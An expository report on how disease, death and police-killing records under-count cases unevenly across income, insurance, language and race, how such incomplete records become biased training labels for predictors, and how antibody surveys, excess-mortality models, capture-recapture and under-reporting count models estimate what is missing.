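# Group-dependent under-reporting in training labels: what predictors inherit from incomplete records, and what can reveal it

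## How cases go missing from records, and why the missing differ by group

Under-ascertainment is the absence of true cases from a record that should count them. Official counts of disease, death, crime and abuse all miss cases, because an event is counted only if somebody recognises it and reports it to a clinic, police station or registry, and somebody there records it and sends it on. If every county lost the same share of its cases, the counts would be too low everywhere, but the ratios between counties would still be correct. In practice, the share lost varies with income, language, insurance and the local health department's funding. A difference between two groups in the record may therefore reflect a difference in illness, in recording, or in both.

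Epidemiologists have long treated under-reporting as a counting problem. It has since become a problem in machine learning too, because a predictor, a program that estimates how likely an event is for a new person or place, learns by imitating these incomplete records.

### From an infection to a county's count

A woman who catches an infectious disease is added to her county's total only if she notices that she is ill and goes to a doctor, the doctor tests her and diagnoses her correctly, and the clinic or laboratory notifies the health department. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) draw this chain as a pyramid, with every infection in the community at the base and the cases known to the national agency at the tip.

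**Symptoms.** Many infections cause mild symptoms or none, so the people who have them don't see a doctor. How many cases are lost this way depends partly on biology and partly on how well people judge when an illness needs attention. Gibbons and colleagues point out that this judgement differs between communities and shifts in outbreak years, when the disease gets heavy news coverage.

**Seeking care** is the step with the best data on groups, at least for the United States. *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (Tolbert, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), a brief from the health-policy organisation KFF, reports that 38.6% of uninsured adults delayed or went without needed care or medicine in 2024 because of cost, compared with 17.0% of adults with private insurance. It also reports that 46.2% of uninsured adults saw no health professional all year, compared with 14.7% of the privately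 insured. Insurance coverage varies by income, ethnicity and state. Among people under 65, 16.5% of those in families below twice the federal poverty level had no insurance, compared with 4.5% of those above four times that level. *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 21.9% of Hispanic adults under 65 were uninsured in 2025, compared with 11.3% of Black adults, 8.5% of White adults and 4.9% of Asian adults. The rate was 18.1% in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 9.0% in states that had.

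These percentages don't measure the chance that a sick person goes unrecorded, because an uninsured adult who saw no doctor may have been well. The figures for language are harder to explain by good health. Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Barriers in Health Care*, found that adults with limited English were more likely than other adults to call their health fair or poor (34% against 19%) but less likely to have had any health-care visit in three years (86% against 95%). A quarter of the adults with limited English said that language had made it hard to book an appointment.

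Fear also keeps people from seeking care, and it can change quickly. In a survey with *The New York Times*, KFF (2025) found that the share of immigrant adults who had skipped or postponed care in the past year rose from 22% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. Of those who did, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance, 42% cited opening hours or location, and 19% cited worries about immigration status. A group's recorded cases could fall over two such years even if just as many of its members were ill.

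In some places, even severely ill people may never see a doctor. *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh* found that over 30% of the people in the community who had severe disease or died of it never saw a qualified provider, and that the poorest cases were less likely to reach the hospitals that supplied the surveillance data.

**Testing.** Official rules and local budgets affect who gets tested more than anything the patient does. Until 12 March 2020, Toronto offered COVID-19 tests mainly to people with symptoms who had travelled to an affected area or been in close contact with a case or a sick traveller. Testing under such a rule finds infected travellers but misses infected people who stayed at home. *Predictors of Test Positivity, Mortality, and Seropositivity* reports that early testing in Orange County, California, was also concentrated in the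 wealthy coastal areas and later spread through the rest of the county.

Such a gap can reverse over time. *Understanding social risk factors of county-level disparities in COVID-19 tests* compared South Carolina's 46 counties by the number of tests per confirmed case, a rough measure of how much a county tests relative to how much disease it has. Counties with a larger Black share of the population had fewer tests per case from April to June 2020, but more from July onwards.

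Local resources can also change the share of infections that a whole county records. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* cites a model that estimated about 8.3 infections for every reported case in the county in the spring of 2020, and about 3.4 by mid-July. Free drive-through testing had opened there on 5 June. The timing is consistent with testing having narrowed the gap, but other causes are possible.

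**Diagnosis.** A test can miss the infection, come at the wrong time, or look for the wrong thing. Clinics short of money order fewer tests and have cruder tools. In *SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence Compared with Confirmed COVID-19 Cases among Children, Colorado, USA*, O'Brien, Cole and colleagues (2023) checked the blood of 829 children for antibodies, which show a past infection. Of the children who had them, 53% had taken a COVID-19 test, but only 16% had ever had a positive result. Evidently, getting people tested isn't enough to ensure that their infections are detected.

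**Reporting.** For most diseases that must be reported by law, the health department waits for doctors and other providers to send in reports. CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text, cites reporting completeness as low as 9% for some diseases. For diseases that laboratories routinely confirm, laboratory reports have largely replaced doctors' reports in many jurisdictions, according to CDC's *Chapter 18*, part of a surveillance manual. Whether a case is reported depends mainly on the staff and systems of the places that handle it, which differ between rich and poor districts. The patient's own income has little direct effect at this stage.

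A legal duty to report cannot recover cases that were missed earlier. German law requires local health departments to pass on every confirmed COVID-19 case, but a blood survey found that undetected infections were more common among people with less education. Kramer, Barrero Guevara and colleagues cite this survey in *Changing socioeconomic inequalities in the incidence and case fatality rates of COVID-19* (2025) and conclude that the true link between deprivation and infection may be stronger than the one in their district data.

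Terms for missing cases vary between sources. In this report, under-ascertainment covers a loss at any step, as defined at the start, while under-reporting means that a health worker saw the case and nobody passed it on. Gibbons and colleagues call the total loss "underestimation", keep "under-ascertainment" for people who never seek care, and count a missed diagnosis in the clinic as under-reporting. *Revealing the hidden burden*, a review of disease monitoring through sewage, uses "underreporting" for every kind of missed case. Distinguishing these losses matters in practice because reminding doctors to file their forms does nothing for people who never saw a doctor.

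### The arithmetic

Write c for the ascertainment probability, the chance that a true case ends up in the record as one. Then

expected recorded cases = true cases × c

and if each step keeps some fraction of the cases that reached it, c is the product of those fractions. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated the whole chain for March to May 2020. Multiplying their average fractions gives this:

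| Step | Fraction kept | Left of 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Had symptoms | 0.834 | 834 |
| Met the criteria for a test | 0.434 | 362 |
| Sought care | 0.365 | 132 |
| Got a test | 0.695 | 92 |
| Test detected the virus | 0.794 | 73 |
| Result reached Toronto Public Health | 0.798 | 58 |

So c was about 0.06, or roughly 17 infections for each reported case. No single step in the table looks catastrophic.

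The fourth row is the least certain. In the city's own survey, only 17 to 23% of people who sought care said they got a test. Desta and colleagues thought this too low to believe and used 75%, a figure from the 2009 influenza pandemic, as the most likely value. Had they used 20% throughout, their estimate would have been nearer 60 infections per reported case. An independent antibody survey gives about 11, with a range from 2 to 47, which supports their choice but doesn't settle it.

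Because the shares of cases kept at each step multiply, modest differences between groups at each step become large ones by the end. If one group keeps 90% of its cases at each of five steps and another keeps 80%, the first ends with 59% of its cases on record and the second with 33%.

Suppose counties A and B each have 100,000 people and 1,000 true cases. County A records 50% of its cases and county B 25%, giving 500 recorded cases in A and 250 in B. Anyone who treats the recorded cases as all the cases will conclude that people in A have twice the risk of people in B, when the risk is 1% in both. Random variation would typically move either count by only about 15 cases, too few to explain the gap. *Wastewater surveillance overcomes socio-economic limitations of laboratory-based surveillance when monitoring disease transmission* similarly argues that recorded COVID-19 incidence in Gauteng,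 South Africa, followed access to testing and economic conditions more than it followed the disease.

With slightly different numbers, the ranking reverses. If county A has 1,000 true cases and records 50% of them, while county B has 1,500 and records 30%, the records show 500 cases in A and 450 in B. County B looks slightly healthier even though it has 50% more cases. This can happen in real data. Among the White, Hispanic and Black children in the Colorado study, White children ranked highest by confirmed cases but lowest by antibodies.

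The counts alone are not enough to detect either error. Recorded counts of 500 and 450 are consistent with equal risk, higher risk in A, or higher risk in B, depending on the two values of c, which the record does not contain.

### The same record as training data

Suppose a health department wants to predict who is likely to have a disease, and builds a table with one row for each resident. The features, x, are the predictor's inputs, such as age, address and past clinic visits. The group, g, is the person's county or demographic group. The true outcome, y, is 1 if the person had the disease and 0 if not, and for most people nobody observes it. The recorded label, s, is 1 if the department has a report of a case for that person and 0 otherwise.

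In these terms the ascertainment probability of a group is c_g = P(s = 1 | y = 1, g), the chance that a true case in group g has s = 1. If false reports are rare enough to ignore, so that the error runs in one direction only, then

P(s = 1 | g) = c_g × P(y = 1 | g)

which is the county formula again, restated as a chance per person. When people use s because they cannot get y, s is a proxy label: a recorded quantity that takes the place of the outcome of interest. Health spending as a measure of illness is another example.

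The builder fits the predictor to some of the rows, the training set, and tests it on the rest, the held-out test set, so that the predictor cannot score well by memorising its examples. In *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance*, Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to the first 60% of their data from the Dallas–Fort Worth area and used it to predict weekly influenza hospital admissions in the remaining 40%. Their features were reports from outpatient clinics, emergency-department records and Google searches. With the clinic reports alone, the typical error per million residents was 1.69 admissions in the richest quarter of ZIP codes and 5.12 in the poorest. Some of that gap may be due to scale, because the poorest quarter had two to three times as many admissions to predict. Scarpino and colleagues attribute the larger errors to thin coverage of poor areas in the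 surveillance data.

The weakness showed up in the Dallas study's test because the outcome came from hospital discharge files, which were separate from the sources with thin coverage. But when the labels come from incomplete reports, the test set is missing the same kinds of cases as the training set.

Studies in this literature often judge predictors by calibration and AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to be positive, and likewise for other predicted risks. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and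 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUC, but it would make a calibrated predictor understate every risk by half. Both measures require labels, and in practice those labels are nearly always s.

To create the labels, the builder matches a list of residents against a list of reported cases by name and date of birth. Residents who appear on both lists get s = 1. The others are left blank, and because ordinary training methods need a value in every row, the builder fills each blank with 0. An epidemiologist would read the blank as meaning that no report had arrived, but in training the 0 means that the person did not have the disease. County B in the first example had 1,000 true cases, a quarter of them on record, so its finished table has 250 ones and 99,750 zeros, and 750 of those zeros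 stand for people who were ill.

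## How epidemiologists measure what the records miss

To find out how many of County B's zeros are wrong, epidemiologists have to count its cases again, using a method that misses different people than the first count did. They can test residents' blood for traces of past infection, count deaths from every cause, measure the overlap between two incomplete lists, or match registers name by name. Each method needs an assumption that may hold for one group and fail for another, which is a problem when the aim is to compare groups.

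### Antibody surveys

Most infections leave antibodies in the blood whether or not the patient ever saw a doctor. Researchers test a random sample of residents, estimate the share who have ever had the infection, and compare it with the share on record:

infections per recorded case = share ever infected / share recorded as cases

Epidemiologists call the result a multiplier, and c is 1 divided by it.

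The share who test positive isn't quite the share infected, because tests err in both directions. Call the chance that the test picks up a past infection its sensitivity, and the chance that it comes out negative for someone who never had the infection its specificity. Then

share infected = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Nationally representative results on SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and testing in Germany* (Neuhauser, Schaffrath Rosario and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that posted test kits to adults across the country, mostly in October and November 2020, and got usable blood samples from 14,781 of them. About 1.3% tested positive. The test's specificity was 0.997, so it would be expected to give about three false positives per thousand uninfected people, which is a lot when only 13 per thousand people test positive. Its sensitivity was 0.811,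 and the infections it missed roughly cancelled the false positives, so the corrected share was again 1.3%.

Antibodies also fade. Neuhauser and colleagues estimated, from 133 participants who had already had a positive swab, that the test detected only 62% of past infections. Correcting for that sensitivity raised the estimated share infected to 1.7%. Health departments had recorded about 0.9% of adults as cases, so estimated infections were 1.8 times recorded cases (95% interval 1.3 to 2.5).

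The multiplier was much higher in poor districts, at 4.2 infections per recorded case (1.8 to 8.6) in the most deprived fifth and 1.7 (1.0 to 2.6) in the least deprived. That puts c at about 0.24 in the most deprived fifth and 0.59 in the least deprived, a large enough gap to reverse their ranking. Official records counted 0.5% of adults in the most deprived districts as cases and 1.1% in the least deprived, while the antibody estimates were 2.3% and 1.9%. However, only 24 people in the most deprived districts tested positive, so the 2.3% estimate is uncertain (1.0% to 4.6%) and the reversal may be due to chance. The evidence that poor districts recorded a smaller share of their infections is stronger, but not overwhelming.

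The evidence is even weaker for education, which is what Kramer and colleagues cite this survey for. Among participants with antibodies, 52% of those with the least schooling had no officially notified infection, compared with 51% in the middle group and 45% of those with the most schooling. The intervals run from 26% to 77% for the least educated and from 28% to 62% for the most educated, so the true shares could be equal or far apart. The least educated adults were clearly less likely to have ever had a swab test (18%, compared with 25% and 26% in the other two groups). People at every level of schooling got tested for symptoms about equally often, but the better educated had more tests after travelling or meeting an infected person.

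A survey can also miss the people whom surveillance misses. Neuhauser and colleagues could not include care-home residents or people with limited German, and about half of the adults they invited didn't take part. They weighted the answers to compensate, but weighting only helps if the people who took part resemble those who didn't. The correction for fading antibodies has a similar weakness. It comes from people with confirmed infections, who were probably sicker and made more antibodies than people whose infections went unnoticed. Both problems would probably make the multiplier too low. Poethko-Müller, Prütz and colleagues (2020) also warn about selective samples and the properties of the tests in *German and international studies on SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence*.

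American surveys from the spring of 2020 show how much fading antibodies can matter. *Estimation of the fraction of COVID-19 infected people in U.S. states* (Noh and Danuser, 2021) cites surveys that estimated the share of infections on record at 4.2% in Missouri, 8.9% in New York and 16.7% in Connecticut. In a second round of testing, the share of people with antibodies had barely changed in Connecticut and Missouri, and it had fallen in Utah, although the share of people who have ever been infected can't fall like that within weeks.

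Surveys are also too small to give a separate c for every county. The German survey found only 192 people with antibodies, fewer than one for every two districts, so estimating local values requires a statistical model of reporting as well.

### Excess mortality

Countries with good death registration record nearly every death, so someone who dies of an infection that nobody tested for still appears in the total, under another cause. Epidemiologists compare that total with what earlier years would have led them to expect:

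excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected

The expected number always comes from a model. In *Update on Excess Deaths Associated with the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Rossen, Branum and colleagues (2021) fitted a model with seasonal terms to weekly US deaths from 2013 onwards. They estimated between 545,600 and 660,200 excess deaths from late January 2020 to the end of February 2021.

Stokes, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 and excess mortality in the United States*, show how much the baseline can matter. Official figures from December 2020 implied that anywhere from 1% to 28% of excess deaths were missing from the COVID-19 count, depending on the threshold. Their own method uses differences between counties. For 2,096 counties with at least 20 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, they fitted

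M = α + β₁M* + β₂C + error

where M is a county's death rate from all causes in 2020, M* is its average death rate in 2013–2018, and C is its recorded COVID-19 death rate. The first two terms estimate what would have happened anyway. If β₂ is 1, each recorded COVID-19 death goes with exactly one extra death overall. Stokes and colleagues got 1.20 (1.16 to 1.24), or 120 extra deaths for every 100 that certificates assigned to COVID-19. The other 20 are 17% of the 120. In total that came to about 74,000 deaths on top of 367,820 recorded ones. The 17% fell to 13% when they adjusted for age and rose to 22% with a different type of regression.

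They then fitted the model separately to different kinds of county. In the table below, the last column is 1 − 1/β₂. Each row except the regional ones covers the counties at one end of the scale, which together hold a quarter of the population.

| Counties | β₂ | Excess deaths not assigned to COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest household income | 1.31 | 24% |
| Highest household income | 1.05 | 5% |
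| Least formal education | 1.29 | 22% |
| Most formal education | 1.03 | 3% |
| Largest Black share of residents | 1.30 | 23% |
| Smallest Black share of residents | 1.16 | 14% |
| West | 1.55 | 35% |
| Midwest | 0.89 | below zero |

The income gap is too wide to attribute to chance. The gap by Black share of the population is narrower, and because it compares counties, it doesn't show whether the missing deaths were those of Black residents. The negative Midwestern figure is a reason for caution about the whole column. The number of deaths that doctors fail to record can't be negative, so β₂ must be measuring something besides missed COVID-19 deaths.

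Excess deaths are not the same thing as uncounted deaths from one cause. If few deaths went down as COVID-19 by mistake, then

excess deaths − recorded COVID-19 deaths = COVID-19 deaths certified as something else + other deaths the pandemic caused − deaths it prevented

Suppose a county has 100 recorded COVID-19 deaths and 120 excess deaths. Its doctors may have missed 20 COVID-19 deaths, or they may have missed none and 20 people died because they put off treatment for heart disease. They may also have missed 35, while 10 more people than usual died of overdoses and 25 fewer died of influenza or in traffic. Some of the frail people who died of COVID-19 would have died of something else that year anyway, which lowers the excess further. A poor county with many overdoses could therefore appear to under-record COVID-19 when it doesn't. Stokes and colleagues cite a finding that only 38% of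 excess deaths in 2020 among adults aged 25 to 44 were recorded as COVID-19, and accidents and overdoses are a large share of deaths at those ages.

*Excess natural-cause mortality in US counties* (Paglino, Lundberg and colleagues, 2024) dealt with part of this problem by leaving out deaths from accidental and deliberate injuries. It covered 3,127 counties from March 2020 to August 2022. According to CIDRAP's news report on the study, *COVID-19 behind thousands of excess US deaths, analysis shows*, there were an estimated 1.19 million excess deaths from natural causes, of which 162,886 were not recorded as COVID-19 deaths. The 90% interval for that second figure is wide, from 14,276 to 308,480. Nationally, there were 15.8 of these unrecorded deaths for every 100 reported COVID-19 deaths, compared with 36.0 for every 100 in counties outside metropolitan areas.

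Excluding injuries still leaves deaths from postponed care, so Paglino and colleagues also looked at timing. The unexplained deaths peaked in the same month as reported COVID-19 deaths or the month before. In a University of Pennsylvania account of the work, Paglino argues that deaths from disrupted care would more likely have come after the peak, and that no region showed this pattern. This is a good argument against explaining the deaths by slow harms, such as late cancer diagnoses, but a weaker one against fast harms, because a person who avoids a crowded hospital during a heart attack would die during the COVID-19 peak too.

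*Excess natural-cause deaths in California by cause and setting* makes a similar case from weekly data, comparing 69,182 excess natural-cause deaths from March 2020 to February 2021 with 53,667 diagnosed COVID-19 deaths. Outside hospitals, certificates attributed only 9,366 of 32,775 excess deaths to COVID-19. The gap may partly reflect a failure to test people who died at home, but some of those deaths may be ones that would normally have happened in hospital. Subtraction leaves about 44,300 diagnosed COVID-19 deaths in hospital and only about 36,400 excess deaths there, so other natural deaths in hospital must have fallen.

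My reading of these studies would be too neat if it treated the whole remainder as missed COVID-19.

Much of it probably was, given the timing, but death totals alone can't separate the two, so researchers in 2026 trained a predictor on individual death certificates.

Deaths can also lead back to infections. If a known fraction of infected people die, then

infections = deaths from the disease / infection fatality rate

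Noh and Danuser used this method for all 50 US states, assuming a fatality rate of 0.66%. They estimated that 19.4% of people in New York had been infected by July 2020, while an antibody survey of dialysis patients gave 33.6%. They suggest that New York had missed many COVID-19 deaths. At the assumed fatality rate, each missed death lowers the estimate by about 150 infections.

Widanagamaachchi, Callahan and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Veteran COVID‐19 Cases Were There during the Pandemic?*, tried a version of the method on 9 million US veterans. The veterans' health system had documented 761,132 cases and 24,366 deaths. Widanagamaachchi and colleagues replaced those deaths with estimates from excess mortality, as high as 90,750, and divided by several fatality rates. A constant rate of 65 deaths per 10,000 infections gave 8.0 million symptomatic cases. Separate rates for each wave gave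 12.8 million, more than the number of veterans. Adjusting those rates for age lowered the estimate to 4.2 million. The estimates therefore ranged from 5.5 to 16.8 times the documented cases, depending on the fatality rate, which nobody had measured in veterans.

The comparison by race is less reliable. Even with the age-adjusted rates, the estimated number of infections among Black veterans exceeded the number of Black veterans. Repeat infections might explain some of the excess, but a more likely reason is that the fatality rates varied by age and wave but not by race. If Black veterans were more likely to die once infected, or died more often of other causes that the pandemic made worse, dividing deaths by these rates would overestimate their infections. The study provides decent evidence that the health system missed most cases, but not much evidence about which group it missed more.

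### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of cases. Suppose County C has a hospital list of 300 cases and a laboratory list of 200, with 120 people on both. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the laboratory list is a fair sample of all cases, and the hospital list contains 120 of its 200 people, or 60%. The hospital's 300 cases should then be 60% of the total, which makes the total 500. In general,

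estimated total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 / cases on both

| | County C | County D |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital list | 300 | 150 |
| Laboratory list | 200 | 100 |
| On both | 120 | 30 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 500 |
| On at least one list | 380 (76%) | 220 (44%) |

The overlap between the two lists suggests that County C and County D had the same number of cases, even though merging the lists and counting names would give County C 73% more.

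The method's weak point is its assumption that the lists are independent. Suppose County D has 500 cases, and half of them are easy to find because they have insurance and live near the hospital. Each of these has a 50% chance of being on the hospital list and a 35% chance of being on the laboratory list. For the other half, the chances are 10% and 5%. The lists will have about 150 and 100 names, but about 45 people will be on both, instead of the 30 expected if the lists were independent. The formula then gives 150 × 100 / 45 = 333, which misses a third of the cases. The estimate also leaves out anyone who had no chance of being on either list.

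Researchers can't detect this problem with only two lists. Two lists give three counts (people on the first only, on the second only, and on both), and the method uses all three to estimate the total and each list's coverage, so no data are left to check the assumption. A third list helps, but researchers must still assume something about the people on none of the lists.

Other errors raise the estimate. If clerks overlook 20 of County C's 120 shared cases because of misspelt names, its estimate rises from 500 to 600. Clerks may well misspell some groups' names more often than others'.

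Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, applied the method to people killed by police in 2015. One list was the federal death-certificate system, which has special codes for such deaths. The other was The Counted, a database that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports. They traced certificates for 991 of the newspaper's 1,086 eligible deaths and assumed that the same share of the other 95 were on the federal list. By their count, 487 deaths were on both lists, 599 were only on the newspaper's and 36 were only on the federal one. The formula gives 1,086 × 523 / 487 = 1,166 deaths, of which 44 were on neither list. Their own model, fitted by quarter, gave the same total (1,153 to 1,184). The federal system had recorded 44.9% of the estimated total and the newspaper 93.1%.

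Both lists depend partly on what the police choose to disclose, so they may well miss the same deaths. Feldman and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that the two lists were as dependent as those from Syria, the most dependent in a set of studies of homicide lists in other countries. This raised the estimated number of deaths missing from both lists from 44 to 111, but the total only to 1,233. *Correction* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier estimate that also allowed for dependence and averaged 1,250 deaths a year.

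The total changed little because the newspaper had listed nearly everyone. The same dependence would raise County C's estimate from 500 to about 684 and County D's from 500 to about 930. So two counties with identical estimates could have very different numbers of cases, and the error is larger in the county with less complete records.

### Matching registers

An inventory study starts in the same way but stops earlier. Researchers collect every register that might contain a case, match the entries person by person, remove duplicates and mistaken diagnoses, and treat the merged list as the full set:

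coverage of a register = its cases / cases on any register

This method needs no assumption of independence, but it overstates coverage because it ignores everyone who is on no register. It would put the hospital list's coverage at 300/380, or 79%, in County C and 150/220, or 68%, in County D. Capture-recapture estimates 60% and 30%. The method therefore shrinks the gap between the counties from 30 percentage points to 11, and it overstates coverage more in County D, where more cases are on no register.

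Matching identifies the people a register missed. Of the 991 deaths that Feldman and colleagues matched, the federal system had given 547 (55%) a cause that didn't mention police, usually assault. These were recorded as deaths but not as police killings (s = 0), most often because the coroner or medical examiner left the police off the certificate. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* adds that the state has a conflict of interest, since it is responsible both for the violence and for recording it.

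The system missed 38% of the deaths in the richest fifth of counties and 58% in the poorest fifth. This difference remained after adjustment for race, age, weapon and several other factors. Before adjustment, the system missed 61% of Black people's deaths and 52% of White people's. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.27, with an interval from 0.67 to 2.42, and Feldman and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of a difference by race.

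Whatever causes the gap, the raw record still includes 39% of the Black deaths and 48% of the White ones. If the true risks were equal, the White rate would look about a quarter higher in a comparison based on that record.

### An outbreak without a second list

Some outbreaks have no survey, few deaths and no second register. Marye, Toth and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Hidden Burden of a Measles Outbreak Revealed by Genomic and Transmission Models*. It began in August 2025 in a close-knit community on the Utah–Arizona border. Few children there had been vaccinated, many residents distrusted the government, and doctors heard of people with measles symptoms who stayed at home. Laboratories in both states report positive tests automatically, so most of the missing cases were probably never tested.

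Marye and colleagues estimated in two ways how many people were infected in the measles outbreak, for which Utah and Arizona had confirmed 585 cases by the end of February 2026. The first estimate used virus genomes from 53% of the confirmed cases. Mutations build up as a virus spreads, so the pattern of differences between samples indicates how many people were carrying it. This method gave 1,798 infections (1,050 to 3,573), or 2,051 with a looser definition of which cases belonged to the outbreak. The second simulated measles spreading through the community's 5,913 residents and gave 2,226 to 2,791 infections, depending on how much sick people isolated. Together, the estimates suggest that the true outbreak was 3.1 to 4.8 times as large as the recorded one.

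The agreement between the genome-based and simulated estimates is weak evidence that either is right, because both assumed that one case would infect 9 people if nobody were immune. They also counted different populations, since the genomes covered linked cases in four states and the simulation covered one community. The simulation depends heavily on the vaccination figures. About 2,950 residents were unvaccinated, and nearly that many people caught measles in the model when behaviour did not change. Any reasonable assumptions seem to imply a large undercount, but the exact multiplier is much less certain.

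The study also doesn't show directly that this community recorded a smaller share of its cases than others, because nobody has applied the same methods elsewhere. In older US studies cited by Marye and colleagues, the estimated completeness of measles reporting ranged from 22% to 67%. Comparing hospital admissions wouldn't settle the question, because families here treated many people at home who would have been hospitalized in other communities.

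## Correcting counts with a model of reporting

An inventory study may find that a country records 40% of its cases of a disease, but a health department deciding where to send nurses needs a figure for each county. Dividing every county's count by 0.4 doesn't change the ranking of counties. To correct the ranking too, statisticians fit a model with two parts, one for how many people in each county fall ill and one for how many of those cases are recorded.

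The standard version, the Poisson-logistic model, dates from 1993. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) explains how it works and where it fails, and uses it to correct tuberculosis counts in Brazil.

### From cases to records

Let Y be the true number of cases in a county and Z the number on record. Y follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which is the usual description of a count of events that happen independently of one another. Each case then has the same chance π of reaching the records, independently of the others, so Z is a binomial share of Y. This π is the ascertainment probability, c in the earlier formulas. Each part has its own regression:

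log λ = α₀ + α₁x

log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁w

Here x is a risk covariate, such as crowded housing, that affects how many people fall ill. The reporting covariate w, such as the staffing of local clinics, affects how many of those people get counted. The second equation uses the log of the odds to keep π between 0 and 1.

Nobody observes Y, so the probability of seeing k recorded cases is a sum over every true number n that could have produced them:

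P(Z = k) = Σ (n ≥ k) [e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × πᵏ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The two n! cancel. Writing m for the n − k missed cases gives

P(Z = k) = e^(−λ) (πλ)ᵏ / k! × Σ (m ≥ 0) [(1 − π)λ]ᵐ / m!

The remaining sum equals e^((1−π)λ), which leaves

P(Z = k) = e^(−πλ) (πλ)ᵏ / k!

So recorded counts are also Poisson, with mean πλ. Similar algebra shows that the missed cases are Poisson with mean (1 − π)λ, whatever the value of Z. The corrected count is therefore the recorded count plus about (1 − π)λ.

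Both independence assumptions can fail. In an epidemic, this week's cases depend on last week's. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (Slater and Bebeziqi, 2025) shows that time-series models fitted directly to under-reported counts lose their usual meaning as descriptions of transmission. Reports can also come in clusters. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) had to count 104 of one university's 119 reports in a year as a single report, because they all concerned the same victim and perpetrator.

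### Different truths behind the same records

Suppose the expected number of cases is 1,000 in County E, which records 30% of them, and 400 in County F, which records 75%. The expected recorded count is then 300 in both counties. Because the distribution of the recorded count depends only on πλ, the two counties are equally likely to record any given number of cases. Yet the right correction adds about 700 cases in County E and 100 in County F.

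More years of data would let us estimate the 300 more precisely, but would not help us choose between 1,000 × 0.3 and 400 × 0.75. In statistical terms, λ and π are not identifiable. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) notes that full reporting, with π = 1 and λ = 300, always fits equally well. An analyst who ignores under-reporting therefore won't discover the mistake by checking the model's fit.

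Most researchers in this field use Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Bradshaw and Blei simulated increasingly large datasets from the model without covariates. With enough data, they could estimate πλ as precisely as they liked, but their uncertainty about π stopped shrinking, and the remaining uncertainty came from the prior. A deliberately vague prior doesn't solve the problem, and they cite earlier work in which some standard vague priors gave an infinite expected number of true cases.

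### Which side does poverty belong on?

Covariates that vary from county to county, such as crowding and clinic staffing, may help, but the analyst has to decide which go in the equation for λ and which in the equation for π. Stoner and colleagues warn that fitting the model will not settle this automatically. Poverty plausibly belongs in both equations, because it brings crowding and poor nutrition, which spread disease, and also keeps people away from doctors.

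Suppose a rich County G and a poor County H have equal populations. G has 1,000 cases and records 70% of them, or 700. H has 2,000 cases and records 25% of them, or 500. An analyst has these records and also knows, correctly, that they include 40% of all cases in the two counties.

| Where the analyst puts poverty | π in G | π in H | Corrected cases in G | Corrected cases in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
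| Risk only | 40% | 40% | 1,750 | 1,250 |
| Reporting only | 47% | 33% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Both, with the true effects | 70% | 25% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Every row matches the recorded counts and the overall reporting rate of 40%. The rich county has 40% more disease on the first map, the two counties have the same amount on the second, and the poor county has twice as much on the third. A correct national reporting rate fixes the total number of cases but does not determine how they are divided between rich and poor counties.

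With hundreds of counties instead of two, the shapes of the two equations carry some information, because π cannot rise above 1 and λ can rise without limit. Even so, Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, showed that two opposite answers can fit equally well. If the same covariate x appears on both sides, with coefficient α for risk and β for reporting, then

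e^(αx) × e^(βx) / (1 + e^(βx)) = e^((α+β)x) × e^(−βx) / (1 + e^(−βx))

The left side has coefficients α and β, and the right side has α + β and −β. Suppose a county of average poverty has 1,000 cases and records half of them, and each step up a poverty scale doubles the cases and divides the odds of recording by four. A county one step up then has 2,000 cases and records 20% of them. A second model starts from the same average county, but each step halves the cases and multiplies the odds by four, so the county one step up has 500 cases and records 80% of them. Both models predict 400 recorded cases there, and their predictions also match at every other level of poverty.

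This happens with real data. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva refitted a published analysis of 1,962 male German workers. The true events were job offers, and the recorded events were job changes, which were the offers that men accepted. In the published fit, educated men received slightly fewer offers and were much more likely to accept them, whereas in the new fit they received many more offers and were much less likely to accept them. The new fit was very slightly better.

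An analyst who is sure that poverty never improves recording can rule out the mirror-image model. The answer is then unique in theory, but it may still be too imprecise to use. Brennan and colleagues simulated datasets of 50 observations in which risk and reporting each had its own covariate, unrelated to the other. The 95% interval for the reporting covariate's effect included zero, however strong the true effect was.

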